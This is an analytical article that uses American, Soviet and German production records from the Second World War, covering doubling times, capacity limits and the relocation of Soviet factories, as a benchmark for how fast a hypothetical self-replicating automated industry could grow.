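# Wartime industrial mobilization as a benchmark for the speed of self-replicating machine industry

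## What is being compared: output, capacity and doubling time

Industrial mobilization is the shift of a country's factories, workers and materials from civilian goods to war production. The largest recorded cases are from the Second World War, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and Germany turned much of their industry over to aircraft, tanks, ships and ammunition within a few years. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now compare these mobilizations with a hypothetical industry of factories, mines and power plants that run without human labour and build more of themselves. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that such an economy could double its output roughly every year (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do the work that people do). The comparison bears on whether a country that mobilized as countries did between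 1940 and 1944 could keep up with an opponent that had such an economy.

The answer bears on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". How large the lead must be depends on the rivals. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum discussion site, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. An industrial lead is therefore decisive only if the other side cannot close it in time.

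A country could gain such a lead without fighting. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, which studies advanced AI, describes a leading country that simply outgrows the others, though probably only if it works hard to stop its technology from spreading. Binder also considers the military route. He argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. This holds if the two economies started at the same size and grow in the same way. But a mobilizing country can raise its weapons output many times over while its industry as a whole hardly expands, so a comparison has to distinguish output, capacity and doubling time, which people often lump together as "production".

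### Weapons, total output and productive capital

Yearly weapons output can be counted in aircraft or tanks. Total industrial output is everything that factories, mines and power plants make in a year, including cars and refrigerators, so adding it up requires prices. This is a problem because prices change when production changes. Binder therefore measures physical output and does not convert it into gross domestic product, because goods become so cheap when machines make everything that today's prices lose their meaning.

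Productive capital is the stock of plants, machines and infrastructure used in production. The OECD manual *Measuring Capital* (2009) defines an asset's productive stock as what survives from past purchases, adjusted for lost efficiency. In its illustration, a ten-year-old lorry counts for less than a new one, and a scrapped lorry counts for nothing. The manual's working assumption is that the services an asset yields each year are proportional to this stock.

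The US Federal Reserve's statistical release *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* defines capacity as the most output a plant can sustain under a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs. Utilization is output divided by capacity. The schedule is the weak point of this definition in wartime. A plant that goes from one shift a day to three produces far more with the same machines, and whether this counts as higher capacity or higher utilization depends on which schedule is considered realistic.

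A hypothetical example shows how much these quantities can differ. A small country has one large car plant, with buildings and machines worth $1 billion. In a peacetime year, the plant makes 100,000 cars at $10,000 each, and a small workshop inside it makes 20 aircraft at $100,000 each. In the first year of a war, half of the plant switches to aircraft. The rest switches in the second year, and the managers add a second shift in the third.

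| | Cars | Aircraft | Total output | Productive capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 100,000 | 20 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| War, year 1 | 50,000 | 5,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| War, year 2 | 0 | 10,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| War, year 3 | 0 | 20,000 | $2 billion | $1 billion |

Suppose a country's aircraft output rises a thousandfold and its total output doubles, while it owns the same machines as before. The increase comes first from conversion, the turning of existing plants and workers to military production, and then from higher utilization. Real conversions also require some new capital, because an aircraft line needs jigs and tools that a car line lacks. How much new capital was added between 1940 and 1945 largely determines what we can learn about machine growth from the wartime record.

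The bookkeeping fits on one line. Let W be the value of a year's weapons output:

W = s × u × a × K

K is productive capital, a is the output that each dollar of capital could yield in a year if it ran round the clock, u is the fraction of that maximum the plants reach, and s is the share of output that goes to weapons. In the invented country, s rose from 0.2 per cent to 100 per cent, a factor of 500, u doubled, and a and K did not change. Neither s nor u can exceed 1, so a country that has converted everything it can and runs it day and night has reached its mobilization ceiling, the highest war output it can get by redirecting its existing economy. After that, weapons output can rise only through a, as workers and engineers learn to get more from each machine, or through K. A self-replicating industry grows mainly through K, which is limited only by the supply of energy, ores and land.

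Weapons production also competes for capacity with growth in K, the capital stock. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that if a factory worth $1 billion makes $1 billion of new plant and equipment a year, the capital stock could double in about a year. If the factory builds fighters instead, it adds nothing to that stock. A country under attack that needs aircraft this spring therefore gives up some capacity for next year. An owner of automated industry faces the same choice, though less urgently if nobody is attacking. Binder's one-year doubling time assumes that an economy reinvests everything it makes; if it reinvests half, he gets 20 months.

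### From annual multipliers to doubling times

Tables of wartime production lend themselves to annual multipliers, one year's output divided by the previous year's, whereas forecasts of automated industry usually come as doubling times. The conversion is short. If output grows steadily by a factor of m each year, after t years it has grown by a factor of m^t. Setting m^t equal to 2 and solving gives t = ln 2 / ln m in years, so

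doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln m

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the annual wartime multiplier for American fighter planes at 2.8, up from 1.25 before the surge. The doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the multiplier. For 2.8, that is 0.693/1.03, or 0.67 years, about 8 months. For 1.25, it is 37 months. A multiplier of 2 gives a doubling time of 12 months, and a multiplier of 10 gives a little under 4 months.

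Growth models often use a continuous rate g instead, with output growing as e^(gt) and doubling every ln 2 / g. A continuous rate of 0.8 a year, a round figure that appears in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, means that output doubles in about 10 months and multiplies by about 2.2 each year. Misreading it as 80 per cent growth a year gives a multiplier of 1.8 and a doubling time of 14 months.

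An 8-month doubling time does not show that mobilization was faster than an automated economy that doubles in a year. The 8 months are the doubling time of the output of one class of weapon, while the year is the doubling time of a whole industrial system, including its productive capital. In the invented country, aircraft output doubled every 12 months from the first war year to the third, but the country's capital did not grow, so its doubling time was infinite.

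A single doubling time also assumes steady growth, and wartime growth was seldom steady. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up*, another LessWrong post, estimated from a quick look at the data that output of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in the first one or two years and then slowed to roughly one doubling a year. On those rough numbers, the doubling time lengthened from between 4 and 7 months to about 12 months, so an average over the whole war would not describe growth in any single year.

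### The base-year problem

That early speed is partly due to the low starting figure. In the invented country, output rose from 20 aircraft to 5,000 in the first war year, a multiplier of 250. If the workshop had made 200 aircraft a year before the war, the same effort in the plant and the same 5,000 aircraft would have given a multiplier of 25, and if it had made none, the multiplier would be undefined. Two years later the country added 10,000 aircraft to its yearly output, about twice what it added in the first year, but the multiplier was only 2.

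Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every 6 months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, with production doubling roughly every 8 years. They call the humanoid trend anomalous. Raising production from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than raising it from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing, which is weak evidence of demand for machines that do useful work.

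The distortion also favours automated industry, which would start from close to nothing, so its first doublings would come quickly but add little. Binder expects the new autonomous sector to grow fast while overall production takes several years to double, partly because the machine tools that make robots are themselves scarce. An automated sector one-hundredth the size of the economy around it needs between six and seven doublings to match it, even if the rest of the economy does not grow. Growth rates are therefore almost useless for judging which is ahead unless the starting quantities are also given.

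### One self-copying machine and a self-copying industry

The phrase "self-replicating machine" suggests a single device that makes another like itself, and the theory began with such a device. The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. Following instructions on a tape, it picks up parts, throws back any the tape doesn't call for, and joins the rest into a duplicate. Then it copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study that proposed a self-replicating factory on the Moon, points out that the machine doesn't have to make its parts, which are already fairly complex. If the parts are complex enough, replication becomes trivial. For example, a robot could "reproduce" just by pushing a fuse into an otherwise finished robot.

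When no parts are supplied, the difficulty is closure, meaning whether a system can make all of its own parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) follows the NASA study in dividing the problem into whether the system can make every part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. An industry can do this more easily than a single machine, which would have to be extraordinary. The book cites Friedman's remark that the factories of the United States, as a system, can clearly produce more of their own kind, "or where else did they come from?" Forethought likewise expects that an individual robot probably will not copy itself, but that a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, could reproduce themselves collectively.

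A self-replicating industrial base is a set of automated factories, mines and power plants that together can produce more of themselves without human labour. The copies need not be exact. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), a proposal for space settlement, defines a factory as having doubled when its mass, energy production and machine production have all doubled. The doubling time of an industrial base is the time it takes to double in much the same sense.

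Self-replicating machine industry would not depend on human labour as the industry of 1940 did. Freitas and Merkle count any manufacturing economy that produces all of its own structure as self-replicating, whether people or machines control it. Wartime American industry came close to that standard, since it could build steel mills that supplied steel for the next ones, but it could not make workers. Every new plant and extra shift drew on a population that grew slowly. An automated industrial base would escape that limit by making its own labour force.

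Mistaking one machine's payback time for the doubling time of the whole industrial base gives a figure that is far too short. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot, running round the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, earns back its price in six weeks. He still estimates that the whole economy would take about a year to double, because robots are only a small fraction of what has to double. The rest includes steelworks, power stations, machine shops and buildings, which take far longer to repay their cost in output.

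A base may also have less than full closure and import the remaining parts, which engineers call "vitamin parts". Studies of space manufacturing reviewed by Freitas and Merkle put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Microchips are the main example of a vitamin part, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), which proposes starting with simple machinery on the Moon, argues that nearly full closure is vastly easier than full closure for the same reason. On Earth, a country whose automated factories make everything except chips can expand, once its stocks run down, only as fast as its chip supply allows or its engineers find ways to use fewer. In a war, some of its chip suppliers may be on the other side.

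### What the evidence can establish

Production counts from 1939 to 1945 show how fast weapons output rose and when the rise slowed, but they don't show whether an aircraft came from a converted car plant or a new one. Records of plant construction and machine-tool output do distinguish new plants from converted ones, and they are the closest historical measure of K. Studies of individual shipyards and aircraft plants help explain why output per worker and per machine rose. Recent surges in production, such as those of drones and artillery shells, help test whether wartime speeds apply to modern goods. Nobody has observed a self-replicating industrial base, so its speed has to be estimated with models, mainly ones based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. These models give the fastest growth that a given set of production methods would allow.

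## American production of aircraft, ships and tanks, 1939 to 1945

In 1939 the United States made 2,141 military aircraft, about a quarter of the German total and fewer than half the Japanese. In 1944 it made about 96,000. Between July 1940 and August 1945 it made almost 300,000, at a cost of roughly $45 billion, nearly a quarter of its munitions programme. These figures come from *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the Army Air Forces. They are among the strongest evidence that an industrial country can multiply its output very quickly when it has to, though the measured speed depends a good deal on what is counted and on the starting date.

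### Aircraft, year by year

The best monthly record is *Aircraft and Equipment*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' statistical digest. It lists factory acceptances (aircraft the Army and Navy took over from manufacturers) from January 1940 to August 1945, both by number and by airframe weight, which is the weight of an aircraft's structure without its engines and most of its equipment. The table takes the 1939 number from the official history. The multipliers and doubling times follow from the formula in the previous section.

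| Year | Aircraft | Multiplier | Doubling time (months) | Airframe weight (million lb) | Multiplier | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | | | | | |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8 | 8 | 23 | | |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 7 | 81 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 9 | 276 | 3.4 | 7 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 14 | 654 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 76 | 961 | 1.5 | 22 |

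In 1941, for example, yearly output grew by a factor of 19,445 / 6,028 = 3.23, which gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / ln 3.23 = 7.1 months. All the doubling times in the table are for yearly output, not productive capital.

Measured by number of aircraft, the growth rate of output peaked in 1941 and fell every year after that. At the 1944 rate, output would have taken more than six years to double. Part of the decline came from the growing base. Yearly output rose by 3,900 aircraft in 1940, 13,400 in 1941, 28,200 in 1942 and 37,800 in 1943, so the increases were still getting larger while the yearly multiplier fell from 3.2 in 1941 to 1.8 in 1943. In 1944 the increase itself shrank to 9,800.

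Yearly totals also do not show when growth ended. Factories delivered 838 aircraft in December 1940, 2,464 in December 1941, 5,489 in December 1942 and 8,781 in December 1943. Monthly output peaked at 9,086 in March 1944, then fell over the rest of the year to 6,585 in December, a quarter below December 1943. The total for 1944 was still 12 per cent above that for 1943, because 1943 had begun at about 5,000 aircraft a month.

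### How the measure and the base year change the answer

Counting aircraft understates how much the industry's output grew during the war, because a small training plane counts the same as a four-engined bomber. Trainers fell from 48 per cent of the aircraft the services accepted in 1941 to 8 per cent in 1944, and the average airframe weight rose from about 3,800 pounds in 1940 to about 10,100 pounds in 1944. *The Production Record* calls airframe weight "the more accurate index".

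Total weight, however, overstates growth. In 1944 the airframe of an average heavy bomber weighed about 23,700 pounds and that of an average fighter about 5,500 pounds. But in January 1944 Boeing's Seattle plant needed 18,600 working hours to build a B-17 heavy bomber, only about twice what Republic needed for a P-47 fighter. Even allowing for the P-47's unusually large size, a pound of bomber took less work than a pound of fighter, so a shift towards bombers raised total weight faster than effort. A third measure, value at fixed unit costs, comes from *War Production in 1944* (1945), the annual report of the War Production Board, which directed the war economy. By that measure aircraft production grew by 28 per cent in 1944, compared with 12 per cent by number and 47 per cent by weight. The value measure also falls between the other two in 1943, and it is probably the fairest guide to growth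 in those two years.

The choice of period matters about as much as the choice of measure. The next table gives the average doubling time of yearly aircraft output, in months, for different first and last years.

| First year | Number, to 1943 | Number, to 1944 | Weight, to 1943 | Weight, to 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 9.0 | 11.0 | | |
| 1940 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 1941 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 10.1 |

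The doubling time calculated for the same industry's wartime output ranges from seven and a half to sixteen months, depending on the measure and the years chosen. Starting from an early year shortens it, and so does stopping at 1943, which leaves out the plateau. The shortest doubling time is based on weight from 1940 to 1943. The longest is based on numbers built from 1941, when the industry had already grown ninefold in two years, to 1944.

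Leaving out civilian aircraft also makes growth look faster than it was. American companies built 6,785 civilian planes in 1940, more than they built for the military, and almost none after 1942. With civilian planes included, aircraft output grew 7.4-fold between 1940 and 1944 instead of 15.8-fold, and the average doubling time was nearly 17 months instead of 12. Most of the civilian planes were small, so this calculation overcorrects, but it shows that some of the early growth came from manufacturers switching from civilian to military customers.

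Growth can look even faster in a narrower category. Heavy bomber production rose from 318 in 1941 to 2,615 in 1942, a doubling time of about four months. Fighter production grew by factors of 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.6 in the years 1941 to 1944. All four are below the wartime multiplier of 2.8 that Denain and Rivière give for American fighters, so their figure must reflect a different period or count.

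### Ships, tanks and total munitions

The U.S. Maritime Commission, the federal agency that ordered most merchant ships, measured them in deadweight tons, the weight of cargo, fuel and stores that a ship can carry. Its main ship was the Liberty ship, a plain cargo vessel built to one standard design. The shipping figures below come from the Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946). The munitions figures come from the War Production Board, which valued everything at August 1943 unit costs so that price changes would not distort the totals. Tank deliveries for 1942 and 1943 are rounded figures from Crawford and Cook's *Procurement* (1952), a statistical volume for the Army's history of the war.

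| Year | Merchant ships (million tons) | Multiplier | Liberty ships | Tanks | Munitions ($ billion) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 0.34 | | 0 | | | |
| 1940 | 0.64 | 1.9 | 0 | few | | |
| 1941 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 2 | few | 8.5 | |
| 1942 | 8.09 | 7.0 | 542 | 25,000 | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| 1943 | 19.27 | 2.4 | 1,232 | 29,500 | 56.4 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 16.30 | 0.8 | 727 | 17,565 | 61.3 | 1.1 |

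Shipping tonnage doubled only about every 13 or 14 months in 1940 and 1941, and then every 4 months in 1942. The country had ten yards that could build ocean-going ships in 1937 and forty by the end of 1941, but the first Liberty ships took about 35 weeks to build, so most of the new capacity delivered nothing until 1942. Liberty ships also have the most misleading growth multiplier in the record. Yards delivered two in the last weeks of 1941 and 542 in 1942, a factor of 271 and a doubling time of six weeks. In 1943 they delivered 690 more than in 1942, but the multiplier was only 2.3.

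Tonnage fell in 1944 partly because of how output was measured, as with aircraft. Yards were switching from Liberty ships to the faster Victory type and to military vessels such as attack transports, which carry little deadweight. The Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1944* gives this shift as the reason deliveries dropped from 10.4 million tons in the second half of 1943 to 8.6 million in the first half of 1944. The Commission found that output in 1944 exceeded that of 1943 when measured by lightship displacement, roughly the weight of the empty ship.

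Tank deliveries levelled off sooner than anything else in the table. The Army received about 25,000 tanks in 1942, but too few before the United States entered the war to calculate a meaningful multiplier. Deliveries rose by 18 per cent in 1943, a rate that would double them in about four years, and fell by 40 per cent in 1944.

Total munitions, the broadest of these measures, grew by a factor of 3.7 in 1942. Its doubling time was about 6 months in 1942, 14 months in 1943 and more than 8 years in 1944. Quarterly figures, unlike the yearly ones, show that growth sped up before it slowed. Crawford and Cook value War Department deliveries, which cover the Army and its air forces, at $390 million in the third quarter of 1940. Deliveries grew by 26 to 37 per cent a quarter throughout 1941 and by 52 per cent in the second quarter of 1942, a rate that doubles output in 5 months. Growth had dropped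 to 4 per cent by the first quarter of 1943. It recovered to around 10 per cent a quarter during 1943, and from the end of that year until the middle of 1945 deliveries stayed between $9.0 billion and $9.3 billion a quarter.

The production curve is S-shaped and steepest in the first half of 1942. By then the country was fully at war and had spent a year and a half on contracts, tooling and plant construction. A forecaster who measures the speed of mobilization from the steep stretch alone leaves out the preparation that made it possible.

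Industry as a whole grew far more slowly than any of these series did at its fastest. According to Time's *Swan Song*, J. A. Krug, the last chairman of the War Production Board, reported in 1945 that the United States had more than doubled its industrial production in five years. That is a doubling time of a little under five years, compared with 12 months for the number of military aircraft between 1940 and 1944.

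### The 1942 dispute over the production targets

President Roosevelt set the targets for 1942 and 1943 far above what industry was then making. He asked for 45,000 tanks in 1942 and 75,000 in 1943, and for 800 merchant ships in 1942, according to *Production Miracles*. The Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1943* records a shipbuilding programme of 12 million deadweight tons for 1942 and 1943 together. The President raised it to 18 million in January 1942 and to 24 million a month later, and by the middle of the year it was almost 27 million.

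Economists working for the War Production Board, among them Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, concluded in 1942 that the military programmes together required more than the economy could make in the time allowed. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, rejected their analysis. The argument went on until the autumn, when the armed services agreed to reduce the 1943 programme.

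The disagreement was about whether a target that cannot be met does any harm. A high target can push manufacturers to do more than they think possible, and official policy relied on this. The War Production Board later acknowledged that in 1942 and 1943 planners deliberately inflated aircraft schedules to give builders an incentive and to ensure they got enough materials. There was also a precedent in Roosevelt's May 1940 request for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft, which many people thought unrealistic. Four years later the industry built nearly twice that number.

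The economists could counter that excessive orders waste resources, because a weapon needs all its parts at once. If orders exceed the supply of steel, copper and aluminium, factories start more tanks and aircraft than they can finish, and metal sits in half-built machines. The War Production Board's account of the early war years describes a similar problem. Once new machine tools were in place, factories could use more metal than the country produced. When the metal supply grew, components such as valves and bearings ran short. In the first 20 months after the United States entered the war, more items missed their schedules than met them. The Martin aircraft plant at Omaha should have had all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half. Some aircraft companies hoarded aluminium that others badly needed.

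Results varied widely between programmes. The yards delivered 8.1 million tons of shipping in 1942 against a goal of 8 million, and 27.4 million tons over 1942 and 1943, about 2 per cent more than the last and highest target. Tank deliveries reached 56 per cent of the President's target in 1942 and 39 per cent in 1943. These results fit the economists' view that the country could meet some of its goals but not all of them together. They don't prove it, because the armed services also revised what they wanted, and the shortfall in tanks may have been as much a choice as a failure.

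The Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed steel, copper and aluminium among the agencies that needed them, came too late to explain most of the rise in War Department deliveries. It took effect only in the second quarter of 1943, and deliveries had already reached three-quarters of their peak in the first. The plan may have helped with the remaining rise, and *The Production Record* credits it with a smoother flow of materials. It was the War Production Board's eventual remedy for poor control of materials, the usual explanation for the troubles of 1942. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, summarise the standard account, in which the Board began badly because it lacked authority and used faulty techniques.

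### Why output stopped growing

The slowdown of 1943 and the plateau of 1944 had different causes. In 1943 the armed forces still wanted more than industry could deliver. Crawford and Cook attribute that year's slower expansion to shortages of manpower, materials and plant, and the War Production Board found that production did not come close to requirements until the last quarter. In March 1943 officials disagreed about why aircraft output lagged. Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, mainly blamed poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials.

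Both explanations are plausible. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 each at the end of 1943, so they had to build most of their management during the expansion. Aluminium was also scarce in the forms that aircraft needed, such as forgings and high-strength sheet. But after the summer of 1943, according to *The Production Record*, aluminium held back aircraft production only in isolated cases. By the end of that year the government had cancelled three new plants for shaping the metal, and aluminium output in the last quarter of 1944 was almost 30 per cent below the 1943 level.

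Labour was the one resource that stayed scarce. Unemployment fell from 5 million in 1941 to about 800,000 in 1944, while the armed forces grew from 1.6 million to 11.4 million. Manufacturing, mining and construction had absorbed many of the unemployed, but by 1944 these industries were losing workers. The aircraft industry employed fewer than 100,000 people in January 1940 and about 2.1 million at its peak in late 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944). By August 1944 its workforce had fallen by 14 per cent.

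Even this does not show that a lack of workers ended the growth of aircraft output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that rising output per worker let the industry meet its schedules with the smaller workforce. The War Production Board described the difficulty as many separate shortages in particular skills, plants and towns. Foundries and cotton mills lacked workers while some aircraft plants were letting them go.

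During 1944 the government cut its munitions production plan for the year from $68.8 billion in January to $65.7 billion in July and $62.1 billion in December. Actual production was $61.3 billion, which is 89 per cent of the January plan and 99 per cent of the December one. The War Production Board gave several reasons for cutting aircraft schedules. Combat losses were lower than planners had expected, the services no longer needed to keep old models in production as insurance against the failure of new ones, and planners removed most of the padding they had added to schedules as an incentive. The Board conceded that some schedules were cut because plants could not meet them. But most of the reasons concern demand, and the fall in aluminium output also suggests weaker demand. Production levelled off in 1944 mainly because the government decided to stop expanding it.

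War production took 9 per cent of American national output in 1941, 30 per cent in 1942 and 40 per cent in both 1943 and 1944, measured in 1939 dollars. Krug's final report also put the peak at two-fifths. Total civilian spending, in the same dollars, fell by less than 5 per cent between 1941 and 1943 and then rose, although civilians could buy hardly any new cars or other durable goods. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history critical of Washington's slow and improvised organisation of the effort, argues that output could have been higher. The American peak is therefore better read as a lower bound on the mobilization ceiling.

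Cutting production was easier than restarting it. In early autumn 1944 officials expected Germany to collapse and prepared to release labour and factories for civilian goods. The German offensive in the Ardennes that December reversed those plans, and the armed services raised their goals again. By then many workers had left, and the War Production Board reported that plants could not quickly bring them back. Aluminium sheet, which had been in surplus a few months earlier, ran short. In February 1945 the Army Air Forces released 1,000 soldiers on 90-day furloughs to work in an aluminium plant in Tennessee. Aircraft output rose to just under 7,000 planes in March, about three-quarters of its level a year before, and then fell until the war ended.

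## Production by countries under attack: the Soviet relocation and German output under bombing

Soviet and German factories, unlike American ones, were within the enemy's reach during the war. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and overran some of its main industrial regions within months. British and American bombers attacked German industry with growing force from 1942. Yet both countries made several times as many tanks and aircraft in 1944 as in 1940. How they did it matters to any country that may have to mobilize while an opponent captures or wrecks its plants.

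### Moving Soviet industry east

The Soviet Union had no plan for moving its factories, although many of its specialised defence plants stood in the exposed south and west. The economic historian Mark Harrison explains in *Barbarossa* (1992) that officials had talked of building inland, but expanding existing sites was always cheaper. They also could not prepare an evacuation, because the idea that an invader might get far into Soviet territory had become treasonous.

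The leadership therefore improvised. On the second day of the war, Joseph Stalin told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into a move to the Urals, the mountains between European Russia and Siberia. On the third day, according to *Industry and the Economy* (Harrison, 2009), he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armour, at Mariupol, and set up a committee to run the wider evacuation. A few senior politicians, including Kaganovich, Kosygin and Shvernik, took personal charge. Meanwhile, the economic planners went on allocating supplies to factories that existed only on paper.

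The first wave lasted until the end of 1941, and a smaller one followed in 1942 when the Germans advanced on Stalingrad. Together they filled about a million railway trucks. According to Harrison, almost half of the plants went to the Urals and most of the others to western Siberia, the Volga region, Kazakhstan or Central Asia. Timing was a constant problem, because plants that left too early lost output they could still have delivered, while the Germans captured those that left too late. Sending plants too far east kept the trucks from returning for the next load, but the front caught up with plants that stopped too soon.

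Historians disagree about how many enterprises moved, and Potemkina and Klimanov's review of Russian research on the evacuation pays particular attention to the conflicting numbers. Harrison gives more than 1,500 for the first wave. *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, an essay in the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, gives 1,523 large enterprises for both years, while South Ural State University's *How many businesses were relocated?* gives more than 2,500. Part of the gap may come from what each count includes, since the 1,523 were enterprises involved in defence production. The number of enterprises is also a poor measure of how much industry moved, because a giant tank works and a modest workshop each count as one. Value is a more useful measure, and Harrison roughly estimates that the evacuation involved up to one-eighth of Soviet industrial assets.

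That eighth was productive capital that the Soviet Union would otherwise have lost, but moving it created no new capital. The machines produced nothing in transit. The interior also lacked the housing, power, railway links and suppliers that the factories needed, and building them took labour and materials from the rest of the economy.

Restart times varied widely. The Kharkov tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Other plants that moved in 1941 still stood idle at the end of 1942 because there was nobody to operate them. Vasilii Emelianov, a defence industry manager whom Stalin sent to restore tank production at Chelyabinsk in the Urals, described in his memoir the installation of a press for turret parts. He thought the job would take four to six months in peacetime. The managers brought in camp beds and food so that the crew could work without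 the usual breaks, and the press was running within two weeks. This was an exceptional effort, and the press and its concrete foundations were already there, so the example shows how fast people can install a machine under extreme pressure but not how fast they can make one.

### Weapons output in a shrinking economy

Weapons output fell while the factories were moving. Soviet plants made more than 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter of 1941 and barely more than 1,000 a month in the fourth. Output of T-34 and KV tanks dropped from 540 a month to 400. In December the aircraft factories met 39 per cent of their production targets and the engine factories 24 per cent. Harrison considers this the worst moment of the war, measured by the gap between what the army needed and what it received.

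Weapons production recovered early in 1942, but basic industry did not. Supplies of coal and electricity had fallen by a third between the first and second halves of 1941, iron and steel by as much as a half, and machine tools by two-fifths. Steel and power fell further in 1942, and economy-wide growth resumed only in 1943. Official Soviet statistics put total industrial output, weapons included, at 77 per cent of its 1940 level in 1942, 90 per cent in 1943 and 104 per cent in 1944. The real dip was probably shallower, since Harrison's *Total Output and the Productivity of Labour in Soviet Industry, 1940-1945* found that the official estimates understated wartime performance by a significant margin.

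The next table gives yearly weapons output in thousands, with the annual multiplier in brackets. The figures come from Harrison (2000), *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, which compares the Soviet and German records. Tanks include self-propelled guns, and the German figures leave out production in occupied countries.

| Year | Soviet tanks | Soviet combat aircraft | German tanks | German combat aircraft |
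|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1941 | 6.6 (2.4) | 12.4 (1.5) | 3.8 (1.7) | 8.4 (1.3) |
| 1942 | 24.7 (3.7) | 21.7 (1.8) | 6.2 (1.6) | 11.6 (1.4) |
| 1943 | 24.0 (1.0) | 29.9 (1.4) | 10.7 (1.7) | 19.3 (1.7) |
| 1944 | 29.0 (1.2) | 33.2 (1.1) | 18.3 (1.7) | 34.1 (1.8) |

Soviet tank output nearly quadrupled in 1942, doubling about every 6 months, while the rest of the economy was closest to collapse. The Soviet Union built four times as many tanks as Germany that year and about as many as the United States. By the last quarter, its total war production was within 5 per cent of its wartime peak. German tank output grew more steadily, doubling about every 16 months from 1941 to 1944. Comparing tank output somewhat overstates Soviet war production relative to Germany's, because the Soviet Union built few warships and hardly any military trucks, while Germany built 939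 submarines.

This surge came as Soviet national output fell by 15 per cent between 1941 and 1943, from $359 billion to $305 billion at 1990 prices. In the formula W = s × u × a × K, K fell and the extra weapons came from the other three terms. The war effort's share of national output rose to more than 60 per cent in 1942. Utilization probably rose too, since the average industrial working week went from 41 hours before June 1940 to 54 or 55 hours in 1942. Output per hour also improved. In engineering and metalworking, value added per hour worked was 82 per cent higher in 1942 than in 1940.

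Harrison attributes the Soviet lead over Germany mainly to mass production. He reaches this conclusion by elimination, having found no clear Soviet advantage in industrial capacity, resources or preparations, and he concedes that the evidence is imperfect. In early 1944 German industry was making 42 types of aircraft and 26 types of artillery, while Soviet industry was making 18 and 5. One Soviet factory built 15,000 aircraft of a single type, the Il-2. In the 1930s the Soviet government had forced standard designs and interchangeable parts on its defence industry, against the resistance of engineers used to craft methods, so the speed achieved in 1942 depended on years of preparation.

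Harrison also fitted the growth of war production in several countries to a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that begins exponentially and flattens as it nears a ceiling:

y = k / (1 + e^(a + bt))

Here y is war production as a fraction of its wartime peak, t is time in years, k is the ceiling, a fixes the curve's position in time and b, a negative number, sets how fast production approaches the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, production grows at the continuous rate −b. For the Soviet Union this is 1.32 a year, so production doubles in 0.693 / 1.32 = 0.53 years, a little over 6 months. The same calculation gives under 5 months for the United States and about 8 months for Britain in the Second World War. As production rises, its growth rate falls in proportion to the remaining distance to the ceiling. At half the ceiling the Soviet doubling time is nearly 13 months, and at nine-tenths it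 is over 5 years.

The estimated Soviet ceiling is only 3 per cent above the actual peak. Output levels off this way when an economy redirects existing capacity. If capacity grew with output, the curve would keep rising until something else ran short. The German series hardly fits a logistic curve. The best fit puts the ceiling at more than 500 times the actual peak, which Harrison calls implausible. He concludes that Germany approached its peak too gradually.

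### What the weapons cost civilians, and what Lend-Lease added

The Soviet Union mobilized more than it could sustain. Harrison finds that total consumption in 1942 was half that of 1940 and that gross investment was zero. Spending on new plant did not cover wear and tear, so the capital stock was shrinking. Farms lost their young men, horses and tractors, and on one collective farm near Moscow teams of eight or ten women pulled the plough. On an average day in 1942 about 9,000 soldiers died, along with at least 2,000 civilians who would otherwise have lived. In the labour camps hunger, cold and overwork killed one prisoner in five that year.

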